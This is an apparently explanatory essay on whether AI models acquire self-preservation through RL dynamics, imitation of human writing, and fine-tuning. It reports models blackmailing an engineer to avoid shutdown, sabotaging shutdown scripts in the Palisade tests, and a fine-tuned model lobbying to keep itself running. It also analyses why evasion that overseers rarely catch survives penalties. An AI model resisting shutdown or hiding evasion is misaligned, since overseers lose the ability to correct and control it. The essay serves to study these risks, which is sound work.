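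AI training has no such bottleneck. Gradient descent changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour, and developers copy the finished weights in full. If a model learned during pretraining what a shutdown is, reinforcement learning could teach it to avoid shutdowns without first giving it anything like pain or hunger. The bottleneck helps to explain why an animal's drive to survive consists of many partial responses, but is no reason to expect the same of a model.

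An agent trained with RL can also learn from its own "death". Suppose a simulated version of the goat is trained with RL on the ledge, again with food worth 1 and a 10% chance of a fatal fall, and that a goat that falls loses the 20 units of food it would have collected in the rest of the episode. A visit is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. The training algorithm uses the scores of the episodes that ended in a fall, so it makes visits to the ledge less likely even if the goat feels no pain.

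### One equation for selection and reinforcement

The equation that describes selection in a population also describes an idealised form of RL. Suppose variant *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of a population and its numbers grow at rate *f*ᵢ. If *f̄* is the average growth rate, the share changes at the rate

d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

In the replicator equation, a variant becomes more common if it grows faster than average, but a rare variant's share rises slowly at first because it has few members to multiply.

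Now suppose a model can respond to a task in several ways, and it chooses way *i* with probability *w*ᵢ. The model has an adjustable number ηᵢ for each way, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

*w*ᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ)

Let *r*ᵢ be the average reward for way *i*, and *R̄* = Σ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ the average over everything the model does. The ordinary policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise *R̄*, which works out as

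dηᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R̄*)

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, rather than the logits. This removes the factor *w*ᵢ:

dηᵢ/d*t* = *r*ᵢ − *R̄*

Whatever the method, the softmax makes each probability change at the rate *w*ᵢ times the difference between dηᵢ/d*t* and its average over all the ways. Under the natural policy gradient that average is zero, because rewards above and below *R̄* cancel out, so

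d*w*ᵢ/d*t* = *w*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R̄*)

This is the replicator equation, with probability in place of population share and reward in place of growth rate. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out the match in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) used it to design an RL algorithm.

The ordinary policy gradient's extra factor of *w*ᵢ makes rare behaviours slow to spread. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the learner wins by matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. When the opponent switches, a learner using the ordinary policy gradient has almost stopped playing tails, and it is slow to start again even though tails now wins every round.

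Both equations simplify training by representing a model as a fixed set of behaviours whose probabilities rise and fall. Real training also changes the behaviours themselves.

### Two variants that do the job equally well

Suppose two variants of a program do a job equally well, but one keeps itself running longer. Suppose also that they reproduce, with each running copy making new copies at a rate of one a day. Plain copies stop at a rate of 0.5 a day and persistent ones at 0.3, so they last an average of two days and about 3.3 days. Their numbers grow at rates of 0.5 and 0.7 a day. According to the replicator equation, the ratio of persistent to plain copies grows as e^(0.2*t*), with *t* in days. If the two start out equally common, the persistent variant makes up 88% of the population after ten days and 98% after twenty.

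Suppose instead that these are two ways a single model might behave during RL, and that each episode's score depends only on whether the job gets done. Both behaviours score 1, so the average is 1 and *r*ᵢ − *R̄* is zero for both. Each keeps its 50% probability however long training goes on. The persistent behaviour still keeps the program running longer, but this doesn't affect the score.

In the final case, the task changes so that persistence increases reward. Some episodes now include a second job, with a shutdown notice before it. The persistent variant ignores the notice and finishes the extra job in one episode out of five, so it averages 1.2 jobs per episode while the plain variant averages 1. The difference is again 0.2. Under the natural policy gradient, the persistent behaviour reaches 88% after ten units of training and 98% after twenty, the same as in the reproducing population.

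The ordinary policy gradient also favours persistence but takes longer, especially if persistent attempts start out rare. When they make up only 1% of attempts, their share grows about fifty times more slowly than under the natural policy gradient with the same step size.

### How an unscored behaviour can spread

Two behaviours that score equally don't always stay in the same proportion during training. Suppose a model starts out plain in 50% of attempts and persistent in 30%, and fails at the job in the other 20%. Failures score 0, and the other two outcomes score the same as each other. By the time the natural policy gradient has reduced failures to 1%, the model is plain 62% of the time and persistent 37%, which is still a ratio of five to three. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the figures are 78% and 21%. With that method, persistence would have gained at the expense of the plain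 behaviour if it had been the more common of the two at the start.

Barzdukas and colleagues proved that this happens whenever two or more behaviours tie for the highest reward and at least one other scores lower. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" effects and emphasises what a model is like before RL begins. A tendency learned from human writing could therefore grow during RL even if it never improves the model's score.

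Behaviours can also spread because they are bundled with something useful. Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", about equally often. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After RL on only the questions labelled A, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A, and fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. RL had never penalised answers to questions labelled B, but the model now refused them because that was part of being Alice. The team built this bundle deliberately, so the experiment shows that such spread is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

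Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that another equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, predicts this kind of spread. Let *s* measure how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one step of training changes that attempt's probability. For a trait that is visible in the model's output, the average level of the trait changes by

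Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

The covariance is positive if training tends to favour attempts that show the trait, whether or not the trait itself earned the reward.

In one experiment, a small language model solved arithmetic problems after reading another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. The suggestions were usually right in some training runs and usually wrong in others. When they had been right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Following suggestions had coincided with correct answers, so training made it more common.

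Persistence could spread in the same way. Suppose half of a model's attempts are persistent, and 60% of those succeed compared with 40% of the rest, because a model that works around obstacles also tries harder at the job. If one step of training reweighted the attempts in proportion to their success, the persistent share would rise from 50% to 60%, even though nobody scored persistence itself. Whether working around obstacles and trying harder go together in real models would have to be measured. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

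### Where survival affects the score

A training method can resemble evolution without favouring survival. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies, which make many slightly altered copies of a model, score each one, and combine the alterations, giving more weight to those that scored well. The paper compares the difference between this method and reinforcement learning to the difference between natural selection and conditioning, because the variation comes before the scoring. But the scores measure how well a model's statements about its own knowledge match its answers, so running longer doesn't raise an altered copy's score.

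In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), small language models copy themselves and pass on variations. To test whether selection could improve such a model, the researchers built one that rarely made exact copies and let it evolve in a population. A variant that stops before copying itself leaves no descendants, so selection directly favors surviving long enough to copy.

The table compares the five processes. The number of rounds for animal learning is Pope's estimate. The number for pretraining is based on the assumption that Olmo 3 was trained on its first 5.9 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million.

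| Process | What varies | What is retained | What is scored | Does survival affect the score? | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits | Genes of those that leave descendants | Copies in later generations | Yes, if living longer leads to more copies | One per generation, or 50,000 in a million years at 20 years each |
| Animal learning | One animal's actions | Habits and associations, until it dies | Pain, hunger and other innate signals | Indirectly, because many of these signals warn of danger | About 1.2 billion in 20 years for a human |
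| Pretraining | One model's weights, which change a little after each batch | Weights that predict text better | Probability given to the next token | No | About 1.5 million |
| Reinforcement learning | Attempts at a task | Weights that make high-scoring attempts more likely | Result of each episode | Only if being stopped changes the result, or if persistence goes along with success | 100 in the arithmetic experiment, more in large runs |
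| Model selection | Checkpoints, models and model families | The chosen weights, and often the methods behind them | Test results, cost, and what developers and users like | Being kept is the outcome, but a model can influence it only through what people judge | A few per model |

Each analogy fits some rows better than others. RL resembles learning because it changes a single system through rewards, but it follows the same equation as selection and can learn from episodes that ended in shutdown. Model selection looks more like evolution, although Hendrycks disagrees with Boudry and Friederich about how much it matters that people choose the models.

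A more useful question at each stage is whether staying in operation changes the score. The two variants in the example did the job equally well throughout, and the persistent one spread only when running longer led to more copies or more reward. Developers can check for this by measuring how interrupting an agent mid-task affects its score.

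## Do models acquire self-preservation by imitating human writing?

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for staying in operation, but it could pass on the attitudes of the people who wrote the training text. They wrote about illnesses, wars and narrow escapes, and some wrote stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. To predict such text well, a model has to learn what someone who fears death is likely to do next. If developers then have it produce the words and actions of an AI assistant, it may use the same knowledge to predict how the assistant would react to a shutdown, and so copy a drive that evolved in people.

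### From predicting characters to playing one

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the word "persona" for a character that a language model can simulate. Its example is a short story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story requires some representation of what each character wants and knows. According to the paper, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

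The chance that an AI character resists shutdown would then depend on which personas fit the situation:

P(resists | context) = Σ P(persona *k* | context) × P(resists | persona *k*)

Suppose a model has learned only two AI personas. A dutiful one makes up 90% of the AI characters in the model's training data and resists shutdown 2% of the time. A rebel makes up the other 10% and resists 80% of the time. With no further information, an AI character would resist in 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 9.8% of cases. Now suppose the prompt mentions a secret affair and a midnight deadline, and that such details are nine times as common in stories about rebels as in stories about dutiful AIs. The two personas become equally likely, and the rate rises to 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 41%, although the AI has no more to lose than before.

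Training on good behaviour would reduce the rebel's starting share. If that share fell to 1%, the same dramatic prompt would produce resistance about 8.5% of the time. But if this training affected only ordinary chats, the rate of resistance in an unfamiliar setting could go back to 41%.

There is some evidence that assistants draw on fictional machines. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories of AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged this response. Assistants also imitate people. For example, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

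Marks and colleagues list comfort with being turned off among the traits that seldom appear in fiction. If they are right, a model predicting how an AI character would feel about shutdown has few examples of calm characters to draw on.

### How far this resembles social learning

A language model learns about danger second-hand, like the laboratory monkeys that learned to fear snakes by watching another monkey. The monkeys came to fear snakes themselves, but a model need not adopt the attitudes it learns to predict. Pretraining rewards it as much for predicting a martyr who accepts death as for predicting a coward who runs. The model learns about many attitudes to death, and something else has to determine which of them the Assistant will have.

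The monkeys also learned selectively, since they came to fear toy snakes but not flowers. Language models have no inherited bias towards the dangers that affect them, and the dangers people write about are mostly ones that don't affect a chatbot, such as starvation and drowning. A company can also switch a chatbot off and restart it later from the same weights. A model that imitates people could therefore react to shutdown as if it were death, even where the comparison makes little sense.

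Finally, the monkeys were copying an animal reacting to something in front of it, whereas a model copies written descriptions, many of them invented. The model also faces no danger that could confirm or correct those descriptions. If novelists exaggerate how often intelligent machines rebel, the model will learn that exaggeration in pretraining.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

If imitation matters, changing the text about AI in a model's training data should change how the model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the team removed the roughly 9% of pretraining documents that were about AI in general or menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, and replaced them with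 repeats of other documents.

The remaining two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which added about 1% to the total. These documents, written in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, described AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In one set the AI made the misaligned choice, meaning the one its developers would not want, and in the other it made the aligned choice.

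The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these. The researchers used the other 1,503, which had no matching documents, to test whether the effect extended to new situations.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
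|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the models trained on ordinary text or extra documents about misaligned AI had only a weak preference either way. The extra documents made no difference on questions they didn't cover. Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new questions, and they worked better than removing AI content. One possible reason is that many of them show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, which a model trained on almost no text about AI will not have seen.

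The questions behind these percentages cover deception, flattery, seeking power and deliberately underperforming, as well as self-preservation. In one, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned option always offered some practical advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, so the questions are relevant to self-preservation, but the effect on answers about shutdown in particular could be larger or smaller than the overall effect.

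The experiment also tests only half of the imitation hypothesis. The team varied the training text about AI but trained all four models on the same kinds of writing about people. Removing people's wish to stay alive from a training set would be far harder, because it appears in so much of what they write.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, using supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on extra misaligned documents also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. Misaligned documents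 did have a lasting bad effect in some versions where they were added near the end of pretraining.

*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports similar persistence for a different behaviour. Models that learned to handle harmful requests before fine-tuning kept much of the benefit afterwards, even when the fine-tuning contained no safety examples.

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* are far smaller than commercial ones and could not carry out long tasks with tools, so the results concern the choices they make in written answers. The team trained each version only once and used no RL. The results are good evidence that training on text about AI can influence a model's choices, but they don't show how much of that influence remains in a large model after extensive RL.

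### Why Claude blackmailed an engineer

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated a behaviour of much larger models. In Anthropic's blackmail test, models in the Claude 4 family sometimes threatened to expose an affair in order to avoid being shut down. The team considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
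2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training in coding and other skills.
3. The safety training had left a gap, and in that gap Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters.

They now think the third is largely responsible. At the time, the great majority of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In the blackmail test it was an agent with access to email, so what it learned in chats may not have carried over. On this view, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

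Two results fit this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to a particular character. In another experiment, the team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

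The team also tried to train the behaviour away directly. They made about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a temptation similar to those in the tests and didn't give in. Training on these only reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%. They then rewrote the instructions used to generate the transcripts so that the AI was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons for refusing. Training on the new transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

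A set of conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas did at least as well as the transcripts, with about a tenth as much text. The AI was never in danger in these conversations. Because they look so unlike the tests, their success is better evidence of a general change in behaviour than success with near-copies of the tests would be.

Finally, the team trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the statement of values that Anthropic wants it to follow, along with stories about admirable AI characters. In the best case, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Some of the stories simply showed an AI staying calm in difficult conversations or setting healthy boundaries. Adding about 12,000 of these reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. This is some evidence for the half of the imitation hypothesis that *Alignment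 Pretraining* didn't test, because the AI's state of mind in the stories was modelled on human psychology.

Something other than pretraining may still have caused the blackmail. Stories about good AI characters might suppress a tendency that came from coding tasks just as well as one that came from science fiction, so their success doesn't reveal the cause.

The evidence against the second explanation is especially limited. The team ran RL on four versions of a small Claude model and found that the benefits of the documents persisted and behaviour continued to improve. But this scaled-down test used only RL tasks meant to make the model harmless, which the team describes as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. It left out the RL that teaches a model to finish long coding tasks, so it can't rule out that such training makes models resist shutdown.

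The model's explanations are also compatible with more than one source of self-preservation. In a typical blackmail transcript, the model reasons that its main goal is to serve American interests and that it could no longer do so after being decommissioned. This is the argument from goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. The model may have worked it out, or it may have been imitating the many fictional machines that reason this way. Imitation and instrumental reasoning can also operate together, if the model learns a character in pretraining and then reasons as that character would.

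### What fine-tuning adds

One published comparison suggests that a model's attitude to shutdown doesn't come directly from pretraining. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked the base and finished versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 how they felt about the possibility that Anthropic might stop offering the model. The base version's reply said it had no strong sense of self-preservation or fear of being shut down. The finished version's reply described "something unsettling about obsolescence", though it added that this was not quite like human death. If the attitude came directly from pretraining, the base version should have shown it most clearly.

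The base model's answer may also have been imitation, in this case of earlier AI assistants. It described an assistant made by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the web now contains many conversations in which chatbots deny having feelings. Imitation can teach a model to disclaim self-preservation as easily as to express it.

The finished model's unease about retirement could be a side effect of a broader change in tone, rather than a sign that later training taught it to value survival. Sofroniew and colleagues found that this training made Claude's responses more sombre across many topics, including when users praised the model extravagantly. They suggest that the training pushed the model away from both gushing enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

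Experiments at Google DeepMind provide stronger evidence that fine-tuning matters. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts, but with answers written by different AI models. The copy trained on answers from a larger Gemini model blackmailed people in a version of Anthropic's test, while the copy trained on answers from the models used to train Olmo 3 largely did not. Since every copy had the same pretraining, pretraining alone can't explain the difference.

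Answers to about 540 prompts that led to role-play were particularly important. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and the other answers to everything else was enough to produce blackmail, while swapping the two sources removed it. Deleting the role-play prompts from the Gemini set had almost no effect. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that it passes this tendency on to models trained on its answers. But role-play may not be the only cause, because nearly every mixture they tried affected the blackmail rate. Including Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts involving refusals also increased it.

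This complicates the explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*, though the two can be reconciled. Marks and colleagues suggest that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give the answer it contains. Pretraining makes the model able to play a character who blackmails, and fine-tuning changes how likely the model is to play it, even through examples that have nothing to do with blackmail.

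In a separate comparison, Google DeepMind found that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. This suggests that RL added little to those behaviours in Gemini, though the team cautions against assuming the same of other models. RL could also influence a model indirectly: if a teacher model acquired a habit through RL, fine-tuning on its answers could pass the habit on to a model without any RL.

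### Teaching a model to argue for its own survival

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to deliberately give a model self-preservation. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on single questions and answers in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, the AI is asked whether it is alive, and it answers that it isn't alive biologically but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work.

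They compared three versions of the answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version, then rewrote it to make the AI's reasons for wanting to continue more explicit. The third version kept the second version's practical recommendation but removed the AI's personal stake.

To test whether the behaviour carried over to new scenarios, another AI system held conversations of up to eight turns with each trained model in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. A judge model scored the conversations for self-preservation from 1 to 10. Models trained on the rewritten answers, which gave the most explicit reasons, scored highest. In one scenario, a model worked on a university help desk during a move to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it available during the move. The judge scored this 8 out of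 10 because the model clearly advocated for itself, though without refusal or deception.

Short dialogues can therefore teach a model arguments that it later uses in longer conversations about different events. It is less clear that the first-person reasons made the difference, because even the third version recommended keeping the AI running and mentioned the practical losses from stopping it. A simpler experiment in the same paper is another reason for caution. A model trained to put its answers to maths questions in a box did so for only 10% of other questions. Adding a sentence that stated the rule raised this to about 95%, but an irrelevant sentence raised it to 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why.

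Models can also pick up attitudes to shutdown that nobody put in the fine-tuning data. For *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is conscious. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the model also expressed sadness about shutdown and a wish for lasting memory and autonomy, though it remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effect was smaller in two open-weight models. The imitation hypothesis can explain this, because in human writing, beings that call themselves conscious usually want to go on existing.

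Ishikawa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to encourage such statements directly in five small models, with 90 questions such as whether the model fears death. The models learned to give more human-like answers. Because the training rewarded those answers, the result shows that people can easily draw out this kind of talk, but it doesn't show that the models would be inclined to talk this way otherwise.

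Training can also teach a model the opposite attitude. De la Fuente and Conmy used other researchers' training data, which teaches a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to answer from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence. The trained model was less likely to harm people out of self-interest in fictional scenarios. But later fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated material could erase this effect while leaving the model's abilities intact. An attitude to survival that comes only from fine-tuning may therefore be fairly easy to remove.

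### Is it only role-play?

Boudry's suggestion that the blackmailing model was continuing a story of office intrigue is close to Anthropic's own explanation. The behaviour can still do harm, because a language model acts in the world by playing a character. If the Assistant has access to email and its part calls for a threat, it sends the threat, which harms the recipient even if the model was only following a plot. In this respect the model differs from an actor who plays a murderer without killing anyone, a comparison some people use to argue that the behaviour is harmless.

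Sofroniew and colleagues make this reply and support it with an experiment. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which characters felt one of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The patterns also appeared in other text that suggested the emotion without naming it. They could then strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model was doing something else, a technique called steering.

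In the blackmail test, the model blackmailed 72% of the time when the "desperate" pattern was slightly strengthened, and 66% of the time when the "calm" pattern was weakened. It never did when "desperate" was weakened or "calm" was strengthened. In one transcript with "calm" weakened, the model wrote, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasant emotions in general don't seem to be responsible. Very strong anger also reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

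The same patterns are active when the model reads about other people's emotions, and they are largely similar in the base model, so the model probably learned them in pretraining as part of predicting characters. They are therefore evidence that the model is simulating a character and that the simulation affects what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the patterns don't show that the model feels anything. The patterns also don't show that desperation is the usual cause of blackmail, because steering can push a model into states it would seldom enter on its own.

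The objection matters for predicting when a model will resist shutdown. A model that resists only because its role calls for it might resist when playing a spy and accept shutdown calmly when playing a patient teacher. This resistance would not be a self-preservation drive, because it would depend on the role. But developers train a model to play the same character, the Assistant, in almost every conversation. If wanting to continue became one of the Assistant's stable traits, it would count as a drive.

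In Anthropic's original experiment, the model misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that it blackmailed people only because it recognized the scenario as a test. It is weaker evidence against role-play in general, since characters in stories also believe their situations are real.

The Assistant's traits also may not explain everything a finished model does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the language model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has alien goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. They see some evidence against the second view, because finished models that are not responding as the Assistant mostly continue text, as base models do.

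But there are exceptions. In one test, a user wrote that a coin flip would decide whether Claude got a task it liked or one it disliked, and the message broke off just before the result. Continuing the user's message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the outcome it preferred a probability of 88% and the other 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually gave each about 50%. Later training had apparently made the Assistant's preferences affect even text written in the user's voice.

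Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could create goals that don't belong to any persona. They point out that networks trained by RL from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go without human examples. Those networks had no characters to imitate, so whatever goals they pursued came from the reward.

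## Does reinforcement learning teach models to avoid being stopped?

A language model starts reinforcement learning with what it has already learned from text, unlike a chess network trained from random weights. Whether this training then teaches the language model to avoid being stopped depends mainly on how being stopped affects its score.

### How a stop changes the score

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 if it finishes a task and 0 otherwise, and it always finishes unless someone stops it. Let *q* now stand for the chance that a stop signal arrives midway. A model that complies gets an average reward of 1 − *q*. A model that evades the stop, for instance by deleting the script that would carry it out, always gets 1, so evading raises the average reward by *q*.

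If the model is disposed to evade in a share *w* of its attempts, the replicator equation gives

d*w*/d*t* = *q* *w*(1 − *w*)

so the odds of evading grow as e^(*qt*). Evasion that starts at 1% reaches 50% after about 4.6/*q* units of training, which is 46 units if stops arrive in a tenth of episodes and 460 if they arrive in a hundredth. The ordinary policy gradient takes longer, as it does with any behaviour that starts out rare.

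Large training runs contain so many episodes that even rare events happen often. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run that generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. If a fault stopped one attempt in 10,000 in a run of that size, this would happen 10,000 times, though the average pressure on the model to avoid being stopped would still be small.

The advantage of evading also depends on what developers do with the stopped episodes:

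| How training treats a stop | Average score if the model complies | Average score if it evades | Advantage of evading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped episode scores 0 | 1 − *q* | 1 | *q* |
| As above, but evasion costs a penalty *P* when overseers catch it, with chance *d* | 1 − *q* | 1 − *qdP* | *q*(1 − *dP*) |
| Stopped episodes are left out of the update | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Complying earns the full reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
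| No stops occur in training | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty puts evasion at a disadvantage only if *P* is greater than 1/*d*. If overseers catch every evasion, any penalty above 1 is enough, but if they catch only a quarter, the penalty has to exceed 4. Some ways of evading are harder to catch than others. With a penalty of 5, an evasion that overseers always notice has an advantage of −4*q*, while one that they never notice still has an advantage of *q*. Training could therefore eliminate open resistance but leave hidden resistance in place.

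Leaving stopped episodes out has the same effect as giving them an average score. In the simple case this removes the advantage of evading, but it may not if stops tend to come late in an episode. Suppose the model finishes 80% of tasks overall, but 95% of those in which it gets far enough to encounter a stop. A model that evades then scores above average in those episodes, which gives evasion an advantage of about 0.15*q* even though no stopped episode received a low score.

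Geodesic has analysed a toy model that matches the first row when *q* is 0.2. Doing a task honestly earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1, just as complying and evading would. If cheating starts out rare, the model first learns to do most tasks honestly. Further training then slowly replaces honesty with cheating, because cheating still earns more. When training uses small samples of attempts, as real training does, the model happens to try cheating early in some runs and settles on it much sooner. A strong initial habit of complying would therefore give a model some protection against learning to evade, but enough training with the wrong reward could remove that protection.

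### Early work on interruption

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that the choice of learning algorithm matters as well. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The robot loses reward on those days, so it may learn to stay inside even in good weather. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behavior that would be best without any interruptions.

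Suppose fetching boxes earns 1, sorting them earns 0.8, and it rains on half of all days. The algorithm Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from what the robot actually does next, including on days when a person takes over. Its estimate falls to 0.5, so the robot stays in. Another algorithm, Q-learning, uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot got to take it. Its estimate stays at 1, and the robot keeps going out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, although a small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible too.

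The proof assumes that an interruption only overrides the robot's actions for a while. If the training data recorded rain as ending the day with no reward, Q-learning would teach the robot to stay inside too. RL for language models usually scores whole attempts, so a stop that lowers the score discourages whatever the model did beforehand, as in Sarsa.

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind included a small version of the problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal, and one square has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the stop. Pressing the button doubles its chance of reaching the goal and takes only a few extra steps, so an agent that maximises reward should press it, although the designers would rather it didn't. Leike and colleagues tested two deep RL agents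 on this and other safety problems and found that neither solved them satisfactorily.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave large sets of questions to language models that differed in size and in how much RL from human feedback they had received. Answers from larger models expressed more desire to gain resources and preserve their goals, and answers from models trained with this type of RL expressed more desire to avoid being shut down.

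The stop-probability example can't easily explain that result, because nobody was switching these models off in the middle of their answers. People rewarded answers they liked, and they may have preferred an assistant that sounded eager to go on helping. The questions also measured only what the models wrote about shutdown, and the models had no way to prevent it.

### Resistance that training never rewarded

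If *q* is zero, RL can't directly reward a model for evading stops, so any resistance must generalise from something else. A likely source is the habit of overcoming obstacles. A coding agent runs into missing files, broken installations and commands it lacks permission to run, and it usually earns its reward only if it gets past them. It may treat a script that is about to shut down the computer as another obstacle.

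Soubki and colleagues also tested the Price equation in a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. As the equation predicts, an unrewarded trait spread when it tended to occur in good responses and declined when it tended to occur in poor ones. If no response showed the trait, it couldn't spread.

If a model is never stopped during training, training can't reinforce evading a stop, but it can reinforce a broader tendency to get past obstacles. How the model then responds to its first stop depends on whether it has learned to distinguish a fault from a decision that somebody made. Training could teach this distinction by including both faults the model should fix and locks it should respect. If getting past a lock lowered the score, the correlation between getting past obstacles and scoring well would be weaker and might even become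 negative.

### The Palisade experiments

Palisade Research ran the best-known test of whether finished models treat a shutdown as an obstacle. In it, the model triggers the shutdown by asking for the next maths problem. The first results, published in July 2025, showed OpenAI's o3 sabotaging the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, extended the test to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to finish the task. Some interfered in up to 97% of trials despite explicit instructions not to.

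Models from different companies behaved differently. In the first round, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted, with or without an instruction to allow the shutdown. With that instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never sabotaged the script either, while three OpenAI models still did. These companies all use RL, so RL by itself doesn't predict resistance. The behavior it rewarded and the model's other training must matter too.

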